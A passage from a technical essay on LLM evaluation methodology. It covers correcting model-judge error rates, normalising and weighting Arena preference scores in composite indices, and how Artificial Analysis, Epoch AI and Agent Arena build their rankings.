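A better reference can't remove most of the disagreement with voters. When DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair directly, its ranking still had a correlation of only 0.495 with Arena's. The correlations for the other four judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because Arena-Hard's prompts are harder than the average Arena prompt and many of the 22 models had similar Arena scores.

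These figures are very different from the 98.6% correlation with Arena reported for Arena-Hard on an earlier set of models. Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic, because a Kendall correlation of 0.48 typically corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67. The models, prompts and judges had also changed. Even so, a correlation near 1 on one set of models does not guarantee a high correlation on another.

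For two or three models, the researchers recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more comparisons than using an outside reference. For a longer list, they recommend running a short trial first and using a mid-ranked model as the reference. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative references.

### Correcting a judge with human votes

An evaluator who knows a model judge's false positive and false negative rates can correct the judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which produce the same two kinds of error.

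Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often people prefer model A to its opponents. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks A when people prefer A, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent. If A's true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will pick A in a share $p$ of comparisons:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term covers the comparisons in which the judge is right to pick A, and the second covers those in which it picks A by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

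$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ picks A 60% of the time, A's true win rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or 50%. If people prefer a model 90% of the time, the same judge would pick it 84% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the weaker model's win rate and understates the stronger one's, which shrinks a true gap of 40 points to 24. Collecting more verdicts from the judge won't fix this, because the error is systematic.

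To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, the evaluator has people vote on a small sample that the judge has also assessed. Lee and colleagues tested this on Arena votes for six models from 2023, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. They estimated the error rates from 10% of the votes and checked the corrected win rates against the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

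However, the intervals were wide, at 9 to 13 percentage points either way. For evenly matched models, that is about 60 to 95 points on Arena's scale, far more than the gaps between leading models.

The intervals are wide because errors in estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ carry over into the corrected win rate. Suppose an evaluator has 200 human votes, and A's true win rate is 50%. If the votes split evenly, using them to correct the example judge gives a margin of error of about 9 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Counting the 200 votes without the judge gives a smaller margin of about 7 points.

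The formula implies that a judge must match people's choices at least 85% of the time to beat counting the same votes directly, if the win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate in both directions. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena data, and none was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

Model judges may not reach that level on Arena, however capable they become. In the 2024 comparison of crowd votes with expert judgements, the crowd agreed with the experts only 73% to 83% of the time, even though the matchups were lopsided. If people's tastes differ, no judge can predict each person's vote much more accurately than that. Judges do better where people mostly agree, and GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a set of simpler instructions.

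The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the human-labelled sample and in the main test. Unlike some other methods, it still works if the new models differ only in quality from those in the sample. But if a new model writes much longer answers or comes from the same family as the judge, verbosity or self-preference bias may change the error rates. An evaluator would then need new human votes that include that model.

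## Normalising and weighting a preference score

Benchmarks and votes produce scores in different units. A benchmark score of 62 usually means that the model got 62% of the questions right, but an Arena score of 1,460 isn't a count or a percentage.

Suppose model P scores 62 on a benchmark and 1,460 on Arena, while model Q scores 58 and 1,500. Q has the higher plain average, 779 to 761, because averaging treats one Arena point as equal to one percentage point on the benchmark. The size of an Arena point is just a convention copied from chess ratings. With a unit 20 times larger, the same votes would give Q a lead of 2 points instead of 40, and P would have the higher average.

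The zero of the Arena scale is arbitrary too. Adding 500 to every Arena score wouldn't change how models rank in a weighted average, since every model would gain equally. But it would change the result of calculations that divide or multiply the scores, most commonly percentages.

### The AI Index's percentages

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a widely read yearly survey of the field. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* stated that the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models on Arena had narrowed from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year, and presented this as evidence that the leading models were converging.

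The report calls this a difference "in Arena scores" but doesn't give a formula. The percentages are probably shares of a raw Arena score, since that calculation matches another of the report's figures. The best American model scored 1,385 and the best Chinese one 1,362, a gap the report puts at 1.70%, and dividing the 23-point difference by 1,362 gives 1.7%.

The percentage gaps can be roughly converted to points using the chart axes. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) charts the top ten without exact scores, on an axis from 1,100 to 1,260. If all ten scores fit on that axis, a gap of 11.9% must be between 130 and 135 points. The 2025 chart's axis runs from 1,300 to 1,380, which makes the later gap about 70 points.

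| Gap between first and tenth | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| As Stanford HAI stated it | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| In Arena points | About 132 | About 70 |
| First model's expected win rate over the tenth | 68% | 60% |
| As a percentage, if Arena took 1,000 off every score | Over 100% | About 23% |

The models did converge, but the percentages don't measure by how much. The percentage gap shrank by 55%, more than the 47% drop in the points gap, because Stanford HAI apparently divided by the tenth model's score, which had risen by nearly 200 points. A reader could also easily take 5.4% to mean that the tenth model was 5.4% worse, which an Arena score can't show.

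Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is better because it prints points beside most of its percentages, such as a lead of 39 points (2.7%) for the best American model over the best Chinese one. It uses only points to describe convergence. The best models from the top four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 a year earlier, so the first company's expected win rate over the fourth fell from 64% to 53%.

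The chapter gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open one as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in its main text. The lead is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower one.

Percentages from different editions aren't comparable, because Arena's scale has changed. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 in Arena's December 2023 update, but the same model has 1,322 in the 2026 edition, which uses style-controlled scores.

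### Putting the scores on a common scale

Normalisation puts scores with different units on one scale before an evaluator combines them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out the standard methods, which economists developed mostly for comparing countries. The first three methods in the table come from the handbook. The other two use a scale that doesn't depend on which models are listed.

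| Method | Formula for a score $x$ |
|---|---|
| Min–max | $(x - x_{\min})/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$ |
| Z-score | $(x - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$ |
| Rank, for rank $r$ among $n$ models | $(n - r)/(n - 1)$ |
| Fixed range of width $W$ starting at $L$ | $100\,(x - L)/W$ |
| Expected win rate against a reference model with score $x_0$ | $100/(1 + 10^{-(x - x_0)/400})$ |

Min–max scaling gives the lowest-scoring model 0 and the highest 1 on every component, which is easy to explain. However, those two models set the scale for all the others. The OECD handbook warns that an outlier can distort the scaled scores, and that min–max can stretch out scores that lie close together. In early 2026 the top 15 models on Arena were within about 46 points of each other. A lead of that size gives an expected win rate of 57%, but min–max over those 15 models would stretch it to the full range from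 0 to 1.

Z-scores depend on the spread of all the models' scores, so the two extremes matter less. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that z-scores may work poorly when the scores have a long tail, as on a leaderboard that still lists many old models. The mean and standard deviation also change from one edition to the next, so a model's z-score can fall because better rivals arrived, even though the model has not changed.

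Ranks are immune to outliers but don't reflect the distance between scores, so a lead of a tenth of an Arena point counts as much as a lead of 100 points. HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, uses a similar method called the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model outscores, averaged over the tests. In January 2024 GPT-4 led HELM with a mean win rate of 0.96, according to Stanford HAI, though it came first on only four of the ten tests. It evidently ranked near the top on the other six, since the mean win rate depends on how many models a model outscores and not on the margins.

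If the evaluator fixes the range in advance, for example by converting a rating of 1,000 to 0 and 2,000 to 100, adding or removing a model doesn't change the other models' scores. However, the width of the range is arbitrary. Doubling it halves every gap between the models' preference scores, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight of the votes relative to the benchmark.

Converting the score to an expected win rate gives it a meaning readers can check. The conversion uses only the difference between two Arena scores, so the scale's arbitrary zero doesn't affect the result, but the choice of reference model does. A 40-point lead between two models becomes a lead of 5.8 percentage points in win rate if the reference is halfway between them, but only 3.2 percentage points if the reference is 260 points below the weaker one, because both models would then win most of their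 votes. A mid-ranked reference is best here, as it was for model judges, and the evaluator should use a version that won't change.

### The same votes with different winners

Now add a model R, which scores 55 on the benchmark and 1,490 on Arena. Q beats R on both, so only P or Q can come first in any weighted average. Let $w$ be the weight on the preference score and $1 - w$ the weight on the benchmark.

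Min–max normalisation turns the benchmark scores into 1 for P, 0.43 for Q and 0 for R, and the Arena scores into 0, 1 and 0.75. With a preference weight of $w$, P's composite score is $1 - w$ and Q's is $0.43(1 - w) + w$, so Q overtakes P once $w$ passes 36%.

Rescaling the Arena scores from a fixed range of 1,000 to 2,000 gives 46, 50 and 49, and the benchmark scores can stay as they are. Q is now 4 points behind on the benchmark and 4 points ahead on votes, so it needs a preference weight above 50% to rank higher overall. Doubling the range to 2,000 points cuts Q's lead on votes to 2 points and raises the threshold to 67%.

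Adding a weak model, S, with 30 on the benchmark and 1,200 on Arena, can change which of the other three models comes first under min–max, even though S is worse than all of them on both measures. At a preference weight of 40%, Q leads P by 0.66 to 0.60 without S, but P leads Q by 0.95 to 0.93 with S included.

This happens because S widens the two ranges by different factors. The benchmark range grows about 4.6 times, from 7 points to 32, while the Arena range grows 7.5 times, from 40 points to 300. Each Arena point therefore loses more of its value than each benchmark point, which favours P because it leads on the benchmark.

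| Method | Q overtakes P above | The same, with S | Arena points per benchmark point at a 40% weight | The same, with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 33% | 33% | No fixed value | No fixed value |
| Min–max | 36% | 48% | 8.6 | 14.1 |
| Z-scores | 37% | 50% | 8.9 | 14.8 |
| Win rate against a model at 1,400 | 42% | 42% | About 11 | About 11 |
| Fixed 1,000-point range | 50% | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Fixed 2,000-point range | 67% | 67% | 30 | 30 |

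The last two columns explain most of the disagreement. Q is 4 benchmark points behind P and 40 Arena points ahead, so under every method in the table except ranks, the two tie when one benchmark point counts as much as 10 Arena points. For the same stated weight, the methods differ in how many Arena points equal one benchmark point, and readers of a composite that publishes only "40% human preference" have to work out that number themselves.

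The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes winsorisation, a way to handle outliers by giving each one the next highest or lowest score. Here S would get 55 on the benchmark and 1,460 on Arena, the ranges would return to what they were, and Q would lead again. But someone has to decide which models are outliers, and on a live leaderboard they would have to do so constantly, so it is simpler to fix the range in advance.

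Some composites multiply components instead of adding them, so that a great result on one can't make up for a terrible result on another. This is risky with Arena scores, because their arbitrary zero again affects the result. With a fixed range of 1,000 to 2,000, the geometric means of the two components are 53.4 for P and 53.9 for Q. Shifting the range to 500–1,500, without changing its width, raises the means to 77.1 and 76.2, which puts P ahead. Evaluators who want to multiply should first convert the votes to win rates, which have a real zero.

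### Stated weight and effective weight

A component with a stated weight of 40% doesn't necessarily account for 40% of the differences between models. Its effective weight is how much it actually moves the composite. Paruolo and colleagues trace the usual formula to psychologists in the late 1960s. For a component with weight $w_i$ and normalised scores $x_i$, in a composite $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, it is

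$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_i x_i,\, y)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}$$

A component's effective weight is its share of the variance in the composite score, so the effective weights of all the components add up to 1. Suppose a composite gives votes and a benchmark 50% each. The benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The Arena scores have a standard deviation of 25, which becomes 2.5 when a fixed 1,000-point range is rescaled to 0–100. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, the votes' effective weight is $2.5^2/(2.5^2 + 10^2)$, or 6%. If their correlation is 0.8, it rises to 18%, because it then includes part of the variation that the two have in common. Both figures are far below 50%, so describing the composite as "50% human preference" would badly mislead readers.

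Z-scores give every component the same spread, but they don't remove the effect of correlation. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who rates professors on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the others and nothing is correlated, publications have an effective weight of 78% and the other two 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for a related measure of the other two, which looks like a slip because the shares must add up to 100% in this case.) The dean then standardises all three. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their effective weights are 39% each, and that of publications is 23%.

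AI composites are prone to this because benchmark scores tend to correlate with each other. For example, a composite might standardise nine benchmarks and one preference score and weight each at 10%. If the benchmarks have correlations of 0.8 with each other and 0.5 with the preference score, the preference score's effective weight is about 7%.

The formula works less well on a short list. In the example with P, Q and R, a fixed 1,000-point range and equal weights give P and Q a composite score of 54 and R a score of 52. The formula gives the votes an effective weight of −25%, even though Q ties with P only because of the votes. The weight is negative because P scores well overall despite having the fewest votes in its favour, so across these three models the composite tends to fall as the votes rise.

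Negative values are one reason Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one component were held fixed. This share is never negative and allows for curved relationships. They applied it to six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that the stated weights rarely matched the components' real importance. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have given the components the importance the developers stated, because of how the components were correlated.

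For a composite with one preference score, the effective weight is probably good enough, as long as the evaluator calculates it over the models that readers care about. A weight calculated over 400 models mostly reflects the difference between good models and obsolete ones, and it may be very different among the top 20.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are popular because nobody has to defend a particular number, but they still depend on how the evaluator groups the components. With nine benchmarks and one preference score, equal weights give the preference score 10% of the total. If the evaluator averages the benchmarks first and then weights that average equally with the preference score, the preference score gets 50%.

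The second option is expert judgement. In a method called budget allocation, each expert divides 100 tokens among the components, giving more tokens to the more important ones. However, experts are judging importance, while the formula uses their answers to set how many points on one component offset a point on another. An expert who gives 40 tokens to votes probably hasn't considered whether this makes one benchmark point worth 9 Arena points or 30.

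Asking for the exchange rate directly would be better. If experts think that one benchmark point should offset $k$ Arena points, the preference weight with a fixed range of width $W$ is

$$w = \frac{W}{W + 100k}$$

Suppose a 20-point Arena lead, which is an expected win rate of 53%, counts the same as one percentage point on the benchmark. The preference score's weight is then 33% with a 1,000-point range and 50% with a 2,000-point range. Because the weight adjusts to the range, the ranking does not depend on the range's arbitrary width.

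A third option is to weight by use. A company might find from its logs that 70% of its requests have answers a program could check, while 30% are for letters and other writing. It could then give votes a weight of 30%. These weights are based on the work the model will do, but they don't account for what is at stake in each request, so a hospital would want to adjust them.

Some evidence favours leaving votes out when scoring questions with checkable answers. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to grade Arena answers to mathematical problems, and kept the 2,143 cases where the graders agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one in only 74% of those cases. A benchmark would have avoided the voters' mistakes.

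Weighting the votes themselves by intended use also makes sense. Jung and colleagues ranked models separately on 53 kinds of prompt. The ranking for server and storage questions had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. Three Claude models outside the overall top 20 were in the top five for data processing, and MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. Someone choosing a model for data processing would do better to use the votes on that kind of prompt, if there are enough of them.

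The researchers built an interface that lets people choose and weight the kinds of prompt they care about and see the ranking change. They tried it with ten practitioners, who found that it helped them look past the overall ranking. Ten is too few to show that people choose better models with the interface.

Finally, evaluators can learn weights from data. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, can do this without a target by choosing the weights that make the composite vary as much as possible. The OECD handbook notes that it gives less weight to components that don't correlate with the others. This is a drawback here, because votes are most useful when they measure something that benchmarks don't.

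### Learning weights from preferences

Another approach is to choose weights that make the benchmarks reproduce a preference ranking, as Gan and colleagues did with a regression on seven voice assistants. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried this with a method called BenchAlign, using results for 4,576 openly available models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. Of these models, 4,364 had complete data.

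BenchAlign gives each question $m$ its own weight $w_m$. If $x_{im}$ is model $i$'s result on the question, the model's score is $s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{im}$. The method then looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \ln\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

where the sum covers every pair in which the target ranking puts $i$ above $j$. Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that $i$ beats $j$. BenchAlign is therefore much like a Bradley–Terry fit in which a model's score has to be a weighted sum of its benchmark results. Nothing in the formula keeps the weights positive, so a model could lose points for a correct answer, which would be hard to explain on a public leaderboard.

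The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows rank correlations with four target rankings. For comparison, it includes the unweighted benchmarks and the single task, out of 52, that best matched the target.

| Target | Unweighted | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
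| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The rise from 0.15 to 0.71 is impressive, since the method had no data on models that large. The result in the second row is much weaker. BenchAlign did barely better on that target than one well-chosen task, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs some positive correlation with the target for reweighting to help much.

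The bigger limitation is that none of the four targets came directly from people. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA label reward models, which are AI models trained to predict how raters would score an answer. These reward models scored each model's answers to prompts from a sixth benchmark, IFEval, which tests instruction following, and those scores produced the target ranking. The result shows that question weights can be fitted to predict a reward model's scores. Human voters may be harder to predict because their tastes vary more, and the two helpfulness targets already gave very different results.

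The method also needed data from around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Selecting the most informative questions beforehand reduced the number of questions to 1,500 with little loss. Some groups of as few as 20 models were enough, but the researchers could identify them only by trying many groups and checking the results. Arena's text ranking has fewer than 500 models, and many of them probably lack public results on individual questions.

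Tuning benchmarks to match human preferences could at best replace collecting votes on new models. It would not determine how to weigh votes against benchmarks. An evaluator who tuned benchmarks this way and then added a preference score would count preference twice.

Evaluators can also check a composite by its agreement with Arena. Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, describe a composite of benchmarks that their company uses internally. They report that it correlates more strongly with Arena scores than MMLU does, though a single multiple-choice exam is a weak comparison. The composite is useful if the company wants to predict Arena scores cheaply but, as with model judges, the correlation doesn't show that it is a better measure of ability.

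### Carrying vote uncertainty into the composite

Arena scores come with margins of error, and a composite should have one as well. For two models on a fixed range of width $W$, the standard error of the difference between their composites is

$$\sqrt{\left[(1-w)\,\sigma_B\right]^2 + \left[\frac{100\,w}{W}\,\sigma_A\right]^2}$$

where $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard errors of the differences between their benchmark scores and between their Arena scores. This assumes that errors in the votes are independent of errors in the benchmark.

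With a 1,000-point range and a preference weight of 60%, Q leads P by 53.2 to 52.4. If each Arena score has a margin of error of 10 points, $\sigma_A$ is about 7.2 points, which gives the composite gap a standard error of 0.43 points. Considering only uncertainty from the votes, there is about a 97% chance that Q is really ahead.

Suppose the benchmark has 500 questions. If the two models' errors are independent, chance variation in which questions are included makes $\sigma_B$ about 3.1 points. This contributes 1.24 to the uncertainty, nearly three times as much as the votes, and the chance that Q is ahead drops to about 73%. Evaluators who report margins of error for votes but treat benchmark scores as exact can therefore miss most of the uncertainty. In practice, $\sigma_B$ is usually somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

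With more than two models, simulation is easier than a formula:

1. Draw a set of Arena scores at random from their estimated errors, including the covariances between models.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark questions from the old one, with replacement, and rescore every model on it.
3. Normalise the new scores, calculate the composite and rank the models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record how often each model gets each rank.

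The third step has to come after the first two. Min–max normalisation always gives the top model exactly 1, so an evaluator who normalises the scores once and adds noise later leaves out the uncertainty in the ends of the scale.

### Showing how ranks depend on the weights

Random error is only part of the uncertainty, because another evaluator might reasonably have chosen a different weight or method. Sensitivity analysis measures how much such choices change the result. Paruolo and colleagues describe a version, from earlier work by two of them, in which the evaluator lists the debatable choices, such as the weights, the treatment of missing scores and whether to include a component at all, and recalculates the ranking under many combinations. For a composite that includes votes, the list should also include the normalisation method and whether the Arena scores use style control.

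With two components, the weights can go in a short table. This one uses the fixed 1,000-point range for P, Q and R.

| Preference weight | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | P | Q | R |
| 50% to 70% | Q | P | R |
| Over 70% | Q | R | P |

P and Q tie when votes have a weight of exactly 50%, and P and R tie at 70%. The table shows that the choice between P and Q depends on how much someone values votes, but R never scores higher than Q at any weight. A single published ranking would not show this difference.

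A long leaderboard can be summarised more compactly by giving each model's best and worst rank over a range of reasonable weights. For weights between 20% and 60%, P and Q each rank first or second, and R is always third. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that makes a favoured model's rank look stable.

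## What published composites do with preference scores

Few published composites for language models include public votes. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, both publish well-known composites without them, though each includes something close to a preference rating. Arena has built two composites from its users' reactions, one of which counts votes directly.

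### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index (November 2026) gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% of the weight each. Most of the index's nine evaluations check a model's work against tests, reference answers or a list of criteria. The score on AA-Briefcase, which has 15% of the weight, also depends on which of two pieces of work a judge prefers.

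AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. The model reads files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and submits finished documents. Judges check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria. They also compare two models' submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for how professional the documents look.

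AA-Briefcase uses only AI models as judges, so it approximates human preference without measuring it. To reduce self-preference bias, Artificial Analysis draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The remaining bias can still affect models unevenly, because about a third of an Anthropic model's comparisons have an Anthropic judge, while a Meta or Mistral model never has a judge from its own company.

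Counting presentation toward a score is almost the opposite of Arena's style control. Both choices are defensible, because layout is part of the job when a consultant writes a report for a client to read, but headings mostly don't matter in a two-line answer.

Artificial Analysis converts the pass-or-fail results into artificial matches between models so that it can combine all three kinds of result in one Elo-style rating. If the three count equally, the judges' preferences on analysis and presentation make up 10% of the index.

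### From a rating to index points

The AA-Briefcase scale gives GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, a rating of 1,000. To put a rating $R$ on the same scale as the other results, Artificial Analysis computes

$$x = \frac{R - 500}{2000}$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model with a rating of 1,400 gets 0.45, which adds 0.45 × 15 = 6.75 points to its index score. A model with 1,500 gets 0.50, which adds 7.5. A 100-point lead is therefore worth 0.75 index points. That is enough to change the order of two models whose other results are nearly equal.

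AA-Briefcase ratings enter the composite through the fixed-range method, with a range of 2,000 points, so 20 rating points count as much as one percentage point on another test of equal weight. AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, each have a weight of 15%, so a 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase counts as much as a lead of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0.

The range is so wide that a model would need a 2,000-point lead, or odds of 100,000 to 1, to gain all 15 index points over another. If a buyer is considering models whose ratings are within 400 points of each other and whose FrontierCode scores differ by up to 40 percentage points, AA-Briefcase can separate them by at most 3 index points and FrontierCode by up to 6. AA-Briefcase would then have a much lower effective weight than FrontierCode, although their stated weights are the same.

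Changing the rating method can also change the ratings' effective weight. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis began fitting the ratings with Crowd-BT, which allows for judges' errors. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but allowing for errors tends to widen the gaps between ratings. Because the range is fixed at 2,000 points, wider gaps between ratings produce larger differences in index points.

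When Artificial Analysis adds a model to its index, it freezes the AA-Briefcase rating that the index uses for that model. Each rating depends on all the comparisons in the fit, so comparisons with new models would otherwise keep changing old index scores. The fixed range also helps keep old scores stable.

Because a model's rating is frozen when it enters the index, the index can contain outdated ratings. Raschka, who tracks index scores in an online gallery of model designs, notes that the published AA-Briefcase rating can later differ from the one in the official total. If a model enters at 1,400 and later comparisons lower its rating to 1,360, it keeps 0.3 index points that it would no longer earn. Stable scores are worth this small error, but current ratings may reverse the order of two models less than half a point apart.

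AA-Briefcase has more influence in some of Artificial Analysis' composites for particular professions. The company's *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives it a weight of 15% for engineering, 25% for law and for healthcare, and 30% for finance, economics, and strategy and operations. At 30%, a 100-point lead adds 1.5 points to the index. The company bases these weights on how often each kind of work occurs in a profession, which is easier to defend than picking a round number.

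### How the index came to include comparisons

In December 2024, Artificial Analysis' composite, then called the Quality Index, averaged four benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and HumanEval. The company's *AI Review 2024 Highlights* also reported public votes, including 1.6 million on images, but only in separate rankings of image, video and speech models. The company still ranks image and speech models by blind votes, separately from its Intelligence Index.

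The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index added pairwise comparisons in version 4.0, in January 2026. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the company wanted its tests to better reflect how models perform in real-world use. It dropped three older tests, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, and added three new ones. One was GDPval-AA, in which a model judge compares two models' work on 220 professional tasks.

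Relying on a single judge model made GDPval-AA vulnerable to that model's biases, and the company replaced the judge with a panel of three in June. In September it added AA-Briefcase to the index at a weight of 15%. GDPval-AA was weighted at 10%, so evaluations with pairwise comparisons made up a quarter of the index. That share fell to 15% in October, when the company removed GDPval-AA in version 5.0. A model's index score could therefore change that autumn just because the weight on judges' preferences had changed.

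### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Few models have results on all 59, so a plain average would reward a model for having taken easier tests. Epoch instead estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. Like Arena scores, the results have no natural zero or unit. Epoch chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

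The formula only produces numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't fit a rating such as 1,500. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for leaving out Elo-style benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, Arena's ranking of models that build websites. The reason is purely technical and doesn't apply to preferences in other forms.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GDPval, the OpenAI test on which GDPval-AA is based. OpenAI had experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A lawyer might compare two legal briefs and choose one or call a tie. These are pairwise votes, but every model is compared with human experts, so OpenAI can report each model's result as the percentage of tasks it won or tied. Epoch's formula can use that percentage without conversion.

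OpenAI counts ties together with wins, which makes the models look slightly better than they are. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% is as good as the experts, but it scores 60%. Arena's rule, which counts a tie as half a win, would give it 50%.

Human and model judgements also affect the ECI through other benchmarks. In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. FrontierCode uses a model judge for part of its marking, and Lech Mazur's writing benchmark has AI models assess short stories. The distinction between Epoch's "Elo-style" tests and the rest therefore depends on how a test reports its result, and is a poor guide to whether subjective judgement affected that result.

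Epoch could include Arena the same way, by converting each score to an expected win rate against a reference model. The Bradley–Terry curve has the same shape as Epoch's curve, and the reference model's score would serve as the difficulty. Against a reference model with 1,400 Arena points, a model with 1,500 would enter the fit with a win rate of 64%, and one with 1,527 with 68%. The choice of reference model would matter less than in a weighted average, because Epoch's fit would estimate the difficulty.

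Epoch explains that benchmarks count for more in the ECI if they carry more signal about a model's general capability, so nobody sets GDPval's weight directly. A benchmark whose scores barely follow the others has little influence. This is reasonable for estimating one general ability, but it has the same drawback for preference scores as principal component analysis. GDPval's influence also depends on which other benchmark results Epoch has for a model. Each model needs at least four results, so GDPval could be one of four for one model and one of thirty for another.

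### Agent Arena

Agent Arena, Arena's ranking of models as agents, combines people's reactions during a task with how well the agent uses its tools. Users see one agent at a time and don't vote between answers. Arena picks the model for each session at random and doesn't reveal its name. In one week around the launch in June 2026, people gave these agents about 160,000 tasks, most commonly to write code.

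Arena's launch article listed five signals in the ranking's headline score. Arena's *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (2026) lists the four that remained on 18 November, when Arena called the ranking the Agent Arena Index. Arena also mentioned file downloads when it announced the ranking, but they were not part of the headline score.

| Signal at launch | What counted in a model's favour | By 18 November |
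|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on a task is "approve" | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Kept |
| Steerability | The user accepts the model's fix after correcting it | Redefined |
| Bash recovery | The model needs few attempts to recover from a failed command | Redefined as Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | The model doesn't call tools that don't exist | No longer in the index |

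For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model:

$$\tau_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \bar{Y}_k$$

Here $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average outcome for model $m$, and $M$ is the number of models. If users confirm success on 60% of tasks with model A, 50% with B and 40% with C, the average is 50%, so the three models get +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena then averages each model's results across the signals with equal weights and calls this average the model's net improvement.

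The best feature of this design is random assignment, which gives models running in the same period the same kinds of user and task. This matters because approval clicks are absolute ratings, which drift as people become harder to please. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight. However, adding a model still changes every other model's score. If model D joins with a success rate of 90%, the average rises to 60%, and A's score drops from +10 to 0 even though its success rate is still 60%.

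Three of the four current signals are people's reactions, so human judgement has a stated weight of 75%. Its effective weight could be quite different. If models' scores span 20 points on Task Completion but only 4 on Bash Reliability, the average will mostly follow Task Completion, unless Arena rescales the signals first.

### Two changes of definition

On 30 September 2026, Arena changed how it scores Steerability. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge, and penalises repeated corrections more than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

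On 12 October Arena replaced its Bash Recovery score, which had a similar fault. The old score counted how many turns a model took to recover from a failed command in Bash, a program for typing commands to a computer. The new score counts failures per command. Suppose model X fails on 2 of 100 commands and needs three attempts to recover each time, while model Y fails on 30 and always recovers at once. Y would do better on the old score, but X would do better on the new one. Arena also replaced its simple rules for spotting failures with a model judge, because the rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as errors.

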